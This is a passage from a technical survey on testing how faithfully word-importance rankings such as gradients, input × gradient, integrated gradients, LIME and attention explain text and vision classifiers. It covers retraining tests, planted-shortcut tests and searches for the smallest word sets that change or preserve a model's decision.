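| Length (unsigned) | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

The length version of input × gradient did better than the signed version in all nine combinations of model and task. The difference was large in BERT, and the signed version scored below random on film reviews. The two versions were almost equal with the CNN on tweets, at 0.613 and 0.636. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were the best overall on faithfulness alone, and the length version did well on e-SNLI with all three models.

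The mean may rank words badly because positive and negative products cancel, which the normalization in transformers encourages. The researchers suggest instead that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words, but dividing every word's total by the same number can't change their order.

The results for the plain gradient cast doubt on the smoothing explanation. Averaging should have smoothed the plain gradient too, but in BERT its mean and its length scored nearly the same, for example 0.772 and 0.781 on e-SNLI. The software may have taken absolute values before averaging the plain gradient, which would make the two versions similar.

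Ranking by length has a drawback for finding a small removal set: it ignores sign, so it puts strongly opposing words near the top along with strongly supporting ones. Liu and colleagues found that the sign of input × gradient was right for about 88% of top items in ordinary attention models, so ignoring it there would lose useful information. In the transformers they tested, the sign was right only about half the time, so there was little to lose.

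## Tests with a known answer or a retrained model

Erasure and deletion are both open to Bastings and Filippova's objection that the decision may change because the shortened input is odd, even if the evidence for the decision is still there.

An invented example shows how this can reward a bad ranking. A sentiment classifier gives the review "a funny and touching film." a score of 1.5, adding 1 for "funny" and 1 for "touching" to a constant of −0.5. A score above zero means "positive", so a ranking that starts with the two informative words changes the decision after two removals. Every review in the training data ended with a full stop, so training did not determine how the model should score a review without one. Suppose that removing the full stop lowers the score by 3. A ranking that puts the full stop first then changes the decision after one removal, so it wins the comparison.

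Removing the full stop changes the output, so in a narrow sense it is the smallest removal set. But it can't explain how the model tells good reviews from bad ones, because every review ends in a full stop.

There is evidence that real models behave oddly on such inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every word of the test texts for RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Only the length of the text remained, so a model should do about as well as one that always predicts the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Pretraining for models of this type includes masks, but usually on only 12% or 15% of the words, and fine-tuning may erase what they learned about masks.

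How inputs are removed can hide the differences between rankings. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans and measured the area under a vision transformer's confidence curve, where lower is better. When they replaced patches with an extreme "black" value, a random order scored 0.355 and the six ranking methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they blocked the model's attention to the patches, a random order scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336. The black patches probably disrupted the model so much that the order of removal hardly mattered.

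### Retraining on the reduced texts

One answer to the objection is to train a new model on texts with words missing, so that such texts are no longer unusual. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For text, it works as follows:

1. Train a model and use it to rank the words in every training and test text.
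2. Mask the top 10% of the words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 20%, 30% and so on, and run the whole procedure again with randomly chosen words.

If performance falls further than it does with random masking, the ranking has found words that carry information about the label.

The retraining test can make an accurate ranking look wrong when the input contains redundant words. Suppose a review calls a film "great" and adds that the writer "liked" it, and the original model relies only on "great". An accurate ranking puts "great" first and may put "liked" near the bottom. A model retrained without "great" can learn to use "liked", so performance stays high, as it would if the ranking had been wrong.

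Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solved this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the ranking after each round. They use the new model, which now relies on "liked", to rank the remaining words and choose the next 10% to mask. Earlier masks stay in place. They tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried the same information and the rest carried none. When they ranked features by the weights of a linear model, only the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal. The difference also appeared in hospital records, which are highly repetitive. For detecting diabetes, rankings by gradient and by input × gradient beat random masking only when the researchers recomputed them.

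### What the retrained models showed

Madsen, Meade and colleagues used RoBERTa and the same recurrent model with an attention layer as Jain and Wallace. Five of their eight datasets were film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes) and sentence pairs that may contradict each other (SNLI). The other three were bAbI tasks, artificial questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of a passage.

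The table gives their summary score. It is 100 if masking the top-ranked words immediately lowers performance to that of a fully masked text, 0 if the ranking does no better than random masking, and negative if it does worse. "IG" is integrated gradients.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | IG | RoBERTa: gradient | Input × gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
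| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
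| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Attention has a higher average than the gradient on all eight datasets and a higher average than input × gradient on six. It did much worse in the deletion experiments, where it needed more removals than any other score with the LSTM. The difference is probably because retraining tests don't require a ranking to capture polarity. A classifier that has to learn from reviews without the word "awful" loses as much as one that has to learn without "superb", so a ranking scores well for finding either word, whichever class the model chose. The 2023 paper reports retraining results for the absolute values of input × gradient and integrated gradients, so those rankings ignored polarity too.

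In RoBERTa, the gradient has a higher average than input × gradient on every dataset. In the LSTM, each has the higher average on four datasets, and input × gradient is much higher on the two sets of film reviews. Some of these differences are well within the margin of error. For input × gradient in RoBERTa on the anemia records, the 95% interval runs from −14 to 31.5. Madsen and colleagues concluded that no score is best for every model and task.

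They also tried masking one word at a time, up to ten, and retraining after each. Masking ten words chosen this way with integrated gradients lowered RoBERTa's performance on the diabetes records to 55%. In the main experiment, masking about 51 words in one step had lowered it only to 65%. This suggests that the usual practice of ranking words once, on the full text, can make removal sets larger than necessary, although the repeated training may also have contributed to the larger drop.

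### Information in the data and information in the model

Retraining produces a different model from the one that made the original decision. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a model that uses only one feature, $x_1$, when another, $x_2$, would have worked equally well. A ranking that puts $x_1$ first is correct, but it fails the test because the retrained model can switch to $x_2$ and be just as accurate. Recomputing the ranking after each retraining helps, because $x_2$ comes next, but the final score then describes a series of models that used different features. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, likewise interprets the retraining test as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

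This is a serious limitation for removal sets. If the model relies on $x_1$ alone, removing $x_1$ may be enough to change its decision, but retraining can't show that. A good retraining score shows that a ranking finds informative words, but changing one particular model's decision may require removing fewer of them.

A retrained model can also learn from which inputs were removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels are an extra clue. In text, the missing words can reveal the label if words are ranked by their importance for the correct label, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues did. If "bad" is masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive. They found signs of this leakage on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when more of the text was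 masked. They argue that leakage can make a ranking look worse than it is but not better.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this test persistently favours blurry attributions, so a method can score better by spreading importance smoothly over neighbouring inputs.

The 2023 paper avoids repeated training. During fine-tuning, half of the texts in each batch have a random share of their words masked, from none to all, so the model is trained on incomplete texts. Researchers can then remove words from its input without retraining it. Performance on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets. This answers the objection for models trained in this way, but not for a classifier already deployed.

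### Planting the answer

The other way to avoid the objection is to leave the texts whole and choose the decisive words in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied texts from three datasets (SST2 and IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not), inserted artificial words at random positions and set the labels according to a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

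They used three rules. In the first, one of two new words appears and determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if a third new word is also present. In the third, both label words appear and whichever comes first determines the label. For the second and third rules, they also inserted single new words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. This taught the model that a single new word does not determine the label, and it made the new words less unusual.

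Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcut rules. The LSTM and BERT models were at least 99.7% accurate on a test set in which every text contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

A good ranking should put the planted words at the top. Precision is the share of planted words that the ranking places first, or in the top two when the rule needs two words. The table averages the published figures over the three datasets.

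| Score | LSTM: one word | Word in context | Ordered pair | BERT: one word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

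The best choice depends on the model. In BERT, the length of the gradient finds nearly every planted word, while input × gradient misses more than half. In the LSTM, input × gradient is clearly better, but its result is perfect only with one word, not with two, and its precision on IMDB for a word in context was only 0.35.

The results of integrated gradients depend heavily on its starting point. For the BERT figures in the table, the method starts from the mask token's vector. With one planted word on IMDB, this gave a precision of 0.99, while starting from the vector for padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length) gave 0.28.

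### Why input × gradient fails in BERT

In BERT, when input × gradient doesn't rank the planted word first, it seems to rank it close to last. On SST2, where texts have about 20 words, it ranked the single planted word first in 29% of texts, but the word's average position was 17. The average in the other 71% must therefore have been between 23 and 24. On IMDB, where texts are about ten times as long, the same calculation gives an average position of 257 when the word wasn't ranked first. Input × gradient apparently gives the word a large score, but often with the wrong sign.

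Layer normalization offers a plausible explanation. BERT adds a position vector and a sentence vector to each word's vector and normalizes the sum, $s_i$, straight away. As shown earlier, normalization cancels almost all the effect of scaling a vector up or down. It also subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of $s_i$ changes nothing later in the model. The gradient in both of those directions is therefore almost zero:

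$$\mathbf{1}\cdot\nabla_{s_i} y \approx 0, \qquad s_i\cdot\nabla_{s_i} y \approx 0$$

The first expression is the sum of the gradient's entries, which determines their mean. The second is input × gradient. In both, large positive and negative terms cancel and leave a tiny remainder whose sign may depend mostly on rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, so a decisive word could rank near the top or the bottom. Computing the gradient's length involves no such cancellation.

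This assumes that the software multiplied the gradient by $s_i$, not by the word's vector alone. The results for integrated gradients suggest that it did. When the path started from a vector of zeros, integrated gradients had the same precision in BERT as input × gradient in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. If normalization follows immediately, every point on that path gives the same gradients apart from a common factor, so averaging them can't change the ranking.

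Bastings and colleagues suggest a different reason for the contrast between the models. BERT has connections that carry information past each layer, which may make its gradients less noisy. That could help explain why the gradient's length works well in BERT, but it doesn't explain why the mean of the same gradient does badly.

### Attention and a planted signal

Zhou and colleagues tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues did not, and used a stricter design. They assigned the labels at random, so that the original text gave no information about them, and then made the articles (words such as "a" and "the") depend on the label. A model that classified more than 97% of the texts correctly had to be using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

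The encoder may be responsible. If it makes the hidden representations as similar as Mohankumar and colleagues found them in LSTMs, the attention layer can pick up the signal from the articles at almost any position. The result is hard to compare with the good retraining scores for attention, because a share of the total weight doesn't show how the words ranked.

No planted-answer test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare these scores, and neither of the two tests described here included attention × gradient.

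### Location and polarity

In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, the length of BERT's gradient ranks the word "eastwood" highest, while input × gradient and LIME rank it lowest. All three rankings could be right. If the word counts strongly against the decision, it has a large effect and belongs at the top of a list of influential words, but someone trying to change the decision should remove it last.

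This difference hardly matters in a planted text, at least when only one word is planted. That word determines the label, so it supports the decision, and no other word has a comparable effect. Ignoring the sign therefore doesn't hurt a ranking by size, and it helps a lot if the signs are unreliable.

Results from the 2023 paper let us separate the two factors. Its models can handle masked texts, so the objection that masked inputs are unnatural is weak here. The test masks words in steps, recomputes the ranking at each step, and measures how far performance falls below its level with random masking. A larger gap means a better ranking.

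| Score | SST2: signed | SST2: absolute | bAbI-2: signed | bAbI-2: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |

Integrated gradients and leave-one-out are far better than the gradient's length on both SST2 and bAbI-2 when they keep their signs. Without signs, they are only slightly better on SST2 and about equal on bAbI-2. A signed ranking can remove the evidence for the correct class and leave the evidence against it, which pushes the model into the wrong answer. The sign makes input × gradient worse, as the planted texts suggest it would. So the gradient's length is better than integrated gradients at locating planted words in BERT, but worse at changing a similar model's predictions.

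Poolpol and colleagues found a similar effect in their MRI model when they averaged each gradient-based map over all the classes, which removes the information about which class a patch supports. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method that combines attention with its gradients across layers, went from 0.336 to 0.409, almost the same as plain last-layer attention at 0.407. Much of the advantage of adding gradients to attention therefore came from the class information. The one model tested classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

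Planted texts can also serve as a flip test. When the planted word agrees with the rest of the review, removing it may change nothing, because the model can still classify the review from its ordinary words. When it contradicts the review, removing it restores an ordinary, natural text that the model should assign to the other class, so the planted word alone is very likely a smallest removal set. Bastings and colleagues also ran their test on contradictory texts and report very similar results, so on those texts the gradient's length in BERT nearly always ranks first a word whose removal alone changes the decision.

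## Comparisons with a search for the smallest set

A ranking can beat every other ranking in a comparison and still require removing several times as many words as necessary. Most of the experiments so far could not detect this, because they compared rankings with one another or with a random order. To measure the excess, an experiment has to search for the smallest set, or one nearly as small.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. Testing the smallest subsets first helps if removing a few words is enough to change the decision. For a text of 104 words, testing every set of up to three words takes 187,564 runs of the model, which is slow but possible. Testing every set of exactly six words takes about 1.5 billion runs.

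### Why scoring each word is not enough

Suppose a text has seven words, A to G, and a model classifies it as "positive" as long as it contains at least one of six pairs: A+B, A+C, A+D, B+E, C+F or D+G. The model's output is the number of complete pairs, which a small neural network can compute with one hidden unit per pair. Removing A breaks three pairs, removing B, C or D breaks two, and removing E, F or G breaks one. Input × gradient gives exactly these numbers, so it correctly measures the effect of removing any single word.

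The ranking is still not perfect. It removes A first and then has to remove B, C and D as well, four words in total, although removing only B, C and D would break all six pairs. Recomputing the scores after each removal doesn't help, because once A is gone, three separate pairs remain and breaking each one takes another removal.

Choosing the fewest words that break every pair is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Proposed answers to such problems are quick to check, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used vertex cover to prove that finding the fewest changes that alter a neural network's decision is NP-complete. Their models take yes-or-no features, and a change can switch a feature on or off. In the example, every word is already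 present, so the only possible changes are removals, and the problem is just as hard.

They also studied the smallest set of features that preserves a decision. The table shows their results for three classes of model. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
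| Fewest features that preserve it | NP-complete | Fast | Harder than NP-complete |
| Does a given set preserve it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |

Linear models are easy in every row because sorting the features by their contributions gives the exact answer, as it did for a single attention layer.

In a decision tree, each path to the opposite decision requires certain features to change, so the smallest set of changes comes from the path that requires the fewest. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a computer can quickly list every minimal set of changes. Finding the smallest set of features that preserves the decision is harder because that set must block all of those paths at once.

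For neural networks, preserving the decision is even harder, because Barceló and colleagues require the chosen features to guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Checking even one proposed set can then mean trying a huge number of combinations of those values. The problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, as shown in the table, which makes it harder than NP-complete problems under the standard assumption that NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are different.

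These are worst-case results. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast method will always work for neural networks, but explaining a model's decision on a typical film review may still be easy.

### How removal sets and retained sets are linked

Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if and only if it contains "free" together with "prize" or "money". For the message "free prize money", the minimal removal sets are {free} and {prize, money}. Removing either set changes the decision, and putting back any word from that set restores the original decision. The minimal retained sets are {free, prize} and {free, money}.

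Every removal set here shares a word with every retained set. If a removal set and a retained set had no word in common, we could remove the first and keep the second, and the filter would have to both change its decision and preserve it.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list. The minimal removal sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal retained sets. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {free, prize} and {free, money} are {free} and {prize, money}, which are exactly the minimal removal sets. The reverse also holds, so the minimal hitting sets of the removal sets are the retained sets. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this for classifiers in general, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the result. A word therefore belongs to some minimal removal set if and only if it belongs to some minimal retained set.

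Researchers can also find the smallest retained set indirectly, by finding the sets of inputs that change a decision and then computing the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set that includes at least one input from each of them. This is often faster than searching for the smallest retained set directly. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers can do it in practice.

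The link also gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest removal set, which no ranking can provide. If no two of four retained sets share a word, the smallest removal set must have at least four words, because it must include one from each.

But the link holds only if a retained set preserves the decision whatever happens to the other words, and most experiments test only the case where all the others are masked. In the earlier review "slow film but funny and touching", {funny} is a removal set, but keeping only "film", "but", "and" and "touching" also leaves the decision positive. These two sets share no words, which is possible because the four words preserve the decision only while "slow" is masked. Lower limits based on masking are therefore only suggestive.

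### Local search

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how far the model's confidence in its original decision fell when they removed or retained a number of words fixed in advance, so their results are not set sizes. For removal, they averaged the falls from taking out 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and a larger fall is better.

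Their parallel local search runs ten searches side by side for each set size. Each one works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of the required size and measure the model's confidence without those words.
2. Swap a word in the set for a word outside it, avoiding any set already tried.
3. Keep the new set if it gives a better result, and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat until the search has used its 100 runs of the model.

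Swapping can correct the mistake in the example with six pairs. Removing A, B and C leaves only the pair D+G complete, and removing D instead of A breaks every pair.

To address the objection about unnatural inputs, Hase and colleagues trained BERT models on complete texts and on copies with most of the words removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the fall in confidence for these models, in percentage points. Each method could use about 1,000 forward and backward runs in total, except the gradient, which needs only one of each.

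| Dataset | Gradient, summed | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.8 | 43.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.3 | 12.2 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.6 | 20.9 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 1.0 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 1.7 | 11.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

Local search beats integrated gradients by 10 to 43 points when both use the same amount of compute. Even random search, which tries 1,000 random sets and keeps the best, beats integrated gradients on every dataset.

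Hase and colleagues turned each word's gradient into one number by adding up its entries, and the plain gradient did very badly in their results. In the planted-word tests on BERT, the mean of the entries, which gives the same ranking as the sum, did far worse than the gradient's length. The table is therefore weak evidence about ranking by length. Hase and colleagues did not test attention, attention × gradient or ordinary input × gradient.

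For very short texts from SST-2, typically of ten tokens or fewer, a search of every possible set found that the best possible average fall was 49.26 points. Local search practically matched this at 49.25, and a good ranking came close, with LIME reaching 45.75. The summed gradient reached only about 3. No such check exists for the longer texts, where even local search may be well short of the optimum.

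The methods rank in a similar order for retention. On SNLI, keeping only the words chosen by local search lowered the model's confidence by 14 points, compared with 33 for integrated gradients. On Evidence Inference, the words chosen by local search made the model about 20 points more confident than the full text did.

On BoolQ, removing the words chosen by local search lowered confidence by 72.8 points in ordinary models but by only 47.8 in models trained on reduced texts. Some of the search's apparent success in ordinary models may come from finding gaps in the text that confuse them. Training on reduced texts could also have taught the other models to use more of the evidence, which would make their decisions harder to change.

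### Greedy search in language models

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the fewest earlier words that could be kept and still lead a language model to predict the same next word. Their greedy search starts with only the word just before the prediction, which the model always needs. At each step it tries adding each remaining word in turn and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the original prediction. It stops when that prediction is the model's most probable next word.

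They compared this with adding words in the order given by several rankings. Two of the three tasks used GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on texts with missing words. In the analogy task, the text mentions a country such as Japan, continues with a distracting sentence, and then refers to "the capital", after which the model should predict "Tokyo". In the Lambada task, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which is hard to guess without the wider context. The third task was German–English translation with a different model. The table gives the average number of tokens retained.

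| Order of adding words | Analogies | Multiple of the smallest set | Lambada | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 22.5 | 4.1 | 60.2 | 10.2 |
| Input × gradient | 38.0 | 7.4 | 68.3 | 13.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 62.8 | 11.3 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 54.6 | 10.8 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 48.7 | 10.7 |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 17.9 | 4.9 |

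The second column of numbers comes closest to directly measuring how far the rankings are from the optimum. An exhaustive search found the smallest retained set for 40 of the analogies. Ranking by attention averaged over all layers kept 2.6 times as many tokens as necessary, ranking by the gradient's length kept 4.1 times as many, and ranking by input × gradient kept 7.4 times as many. Vafa and colleagues attempted 50 analogies and used only those whose smallest set had six tokens or fewer, so these were the easier cases.

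The rankings mostly put the right words near the top, but they do worse at completing the set. On the analogies, at least 99% of each method's sets contained the key word, such as "Japan". On Lambada, the first five tokens chosen by all-layer attention matched people's choices better than the first five from greedy search. But for one sentence in which GPT-2 predicts "constitutionality", the greedy set is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". A ranking that put "the" in fortieth place would have to keep the 39 tokens above it too. Greedy search avoids this because it chooses each word based on what the words already in the set are missing.

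Greedy search can overlook two words that affect a prediction only in combination, because it chooses one word at a time and neither helps alone. Its average of 1.2 times the optimum suggests this was rarely a serious problem in the analogies.

Attention outperforms the gradients on the two GPT-2 tasks, which agrees with the deletion experiments on transformers. However, the GPT-2 results are for sets of inputs that are kept, and may not carry over to sets that are removed.

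### Backward selection

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) also measured retention, but its search starts with the full text. The method masks one word at a time, always the word whose loss leaves the model's output highest, until every word is masked. It then puts words back in reverse order until the output is high enough for the original decision.

The method masks every word before putting any back because the output can fall below the threshold and then rise again as more words are masked. Stopping at the first fall could therefore retain more words than necessary. Working backward also suits words that act together, because each word is tested alongside all the others not yet masked. In "free prize money", masking "free" would lose the decision immediately, so the method masks "prize" or "money" first and ends up retaining two words.

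Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single word in the resulting set loses the decision. A smaller set made of different words may still exist.

They tested the method on an LSTM that rates beer reviews. When integrated gradients, LIME and a leave-one-out ranking were limited to the number of words that backward selection chose, the words they picked often failed to preserve the decision. When they could add words until the decision was preserved, their sets were significantly larger than those from backward selection. The results were similar for convolutional networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. The comparison did not include attention or plain gradients.

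After finding one retained set, the method masks it and looks for another among the remaining words, and repeats this until the words left no longer support the decision. One beer review yielded three separate sets for its positive rating of aroma. Removing all three must change the decision, so their union is a removal set, though probably a larger one than necessary. If each set preserved the decision whatever happened to the other words, the hitting-set link would also show that at least three words must be removed to change the decision.

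Carter and colleagues prefer retained sets. They argue that a search for a small removal set can find "adversarial artifacts", which are odd combinations of inputs that change the decision but are hard to interpret. The risk is real, and training on incomplete texts reduces it. But retained sets have a similar problem, since a text with 95% of its words masked is even less natural than one with 5% masked.

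The retained set can also be somewhat less informative than the removal set. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues involving a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. The smallest retained set is a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the search correctly found a set that met the definition of a good explanation, so the fault is in the definition. The size of the removal set at least reflects the margin, since with ten 8s and four 1s it takes six removals to change the answer.

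### Beam search

Madsen and colleagues measured removal in models fine-tuned on masked texts. One of their scores comes from a beam search, an idea they take from Zhou and Shah. A beam search builds an order for masking the words and keeps several of the best partial orders at each step, whereas a greedy search keeps only one. In the example with six pairs, a greedy search keeps only the order beginning with A. A beam search that keeps enough alternatives can also follow the order beginning with B and reach the three-word solution.

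They generally found that scores obtained by masking words, which include leave-one-out and beam search, were more faithful than gradient-based scores. Leave-one-out did well in the results given earlier, but unlike beam search, it can't account for how masking one word changes the importance of another. However, their measure adds up the loss of performance as more of the text is removed, so a good result shows that the whole ranking is good but doesn't give the size of the smallest removal set.

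### What a search costs, and starting one from a ranking

The following figures are for a text of 100 words and count complete runs of the model.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Leave-one-out ranking | 101 |
| Greedy search for a seven-word retained set | 679 |
| Local search, one set size | 1,000 |
| Backward selection, one retained set | 5,050 |
| Beam search keeping ten orders, all words | about 50,000 |

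Testing any ranking adds one run for each word removed. The runs also differ in length. Greedy search feeds the model only a few words at a time, and on the analogies it took Vafa and colleagues 0.3 seconds on average, while exhaustive search took more than a minute. On the long texts of Evidence Inference, Hase and colleagues needed 2.5 minutes to compute gradients for 500 texts, or about 0.3 seconds per text, and 5 hours for local search at one set size, or about 36 seconds per text. That is probably too slow for explaining a million decisions, though a developer investigating one strange decision can easily wait that long.

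A ranking can also be the better choice when the compute budget is small, because one ranking covers every set size, while local search has to start again for each size. When Hase and colleagues cut the search to 250 runs per size, LIME's ranking produced larger falls in confidence than local search on all four datasets with long texts. On MultiRC, confidence fell by 28.6 points with LIME and 17.5 with local search.

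Simple attempts to let a ranking guide the search did badly. Hase and colleagues used 250 runs to produce a LIME ranking and 750 to test sets in the order the ranking suggested. For removal, this did worse than using all 1,000 runs for LIME on all four datasets of long texts. The shorter LIME stage gives a noisier ranking, and the sets tested next are probably very similar, since they differ mainly in words near the cut-off. Another method, which used gradients to choose which words to swap, did worse than random search on four of the five datasets and about the same on the other.

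We can combine the ranking and the search with fewer model runs by removing words in ranked order until the decision changes, then trying to put them back. In the review "slow film but funny and touching", the attention ranking had to remove "film", "slow" and "funny". The decision stays changed when we put back "slow" and then "film", which leaves {funny}, the smallest removal set. The order of these checks can matter. Here "film" can't go back until "slow" has, so we have to repeat the checks until no single word can return. For a removal set of 30 words, each round takes at most 30 runs.

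Putting words back would help attention most, because many of the words it removes needlessly are ones that opposed the decision, and those are easy to put back. This could shrink the differences between rankings, at least where the sets are small, but it can't correct every mistake. In the example with six pairs, removing A, E, F and G changes the decision, and none of them can be put back without undoing the change, but removing only B, C and D would have been enough. A local search for a three-word set could start from those four words. None of the four studies tried either step with a ranking by attention, by the gradient's length or by attention × gradient, so nobody has shown how many runs a good ranking would save.

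## Measurements on large language models and vision transformers

The classifiers in the early experiments had one attention weight per word and chose among a handful of classes. In BERT, each of the 144 heads computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so a text of 200 tokens produces 5.76 million attention weights. A model that writes text chooses each token from its whole vocabulary.

To compare rankings on such models, researchers have to decide how to reduce these weights to one number per word and what counts as a changed output. Both decisions strongly affect the results.

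### Reducing many layers to one ranking

We can average the attention weights over all heads and layers, or use only the last layer. Neither method tracks information that passes through intermediate positions. If position 5 attends to word 3 in one layer and the final position attends to position 5 in the next, word 3 affects the output even if the final position never attends to it directly.

Attention rollout tracks such routes by multiplying the layers' attention tables together. The formula, as given by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, is

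$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

where $A_L$ is the attention in layer $L$, averaged over the heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection that carries each position's content past the attention layer. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, rollout was the most stable of 13 methods when the researchers slightly changed the image, but its maps were almost flat. When many patches have nearly equal scores, tiny differences decide which one goes first. Rollout also ignores the class, so it can't distinguish supporting patches from opposing ones.

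Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, combined attention with its gradient in every layer of BERT. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model and store all the attention tables.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Replace negative gradients with zero, then multiply each attention weight by its gradient.
4. For each word, average the products over all heads, all layers and all positions that attend to it.

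As a formula, word $i$ gets the score

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{lm}_{ij}\,\max\left(0,\, G^{lm}_{ij}\right)$$

where $A^{lm}_{ij}$ is the attention that word $i$ receives from position $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$, and $G^{lm}_{ij}$ is its gradient. There are $L$ layers, $M$ heads per layer and $N$ tokens.

In the one-layer model, attention × gradient was an item's exact contribution to the class score. In a transformer, changing one attention weight also changes later computations, so the product only estimates how far the score would fall without that connection. The signed sum of the products over all of a word's connections estimates the effect of cutting them all at once, ignoring the rescaling of the other weights. This is a first-order Taylor estimate, like input × gradient. The signed sum is therefore the closest equivalent of the one-layer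 score, but Grad-SAM differs by discarding the negative gradients.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether this helps by masking the top-ranked 20% of words and measuring how far BERT's accuracy fell. A larger fall indicates a better ranking.

| Score | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Attention gradient | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
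| Attention × gradient, signed | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Positive gradients only | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.122 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

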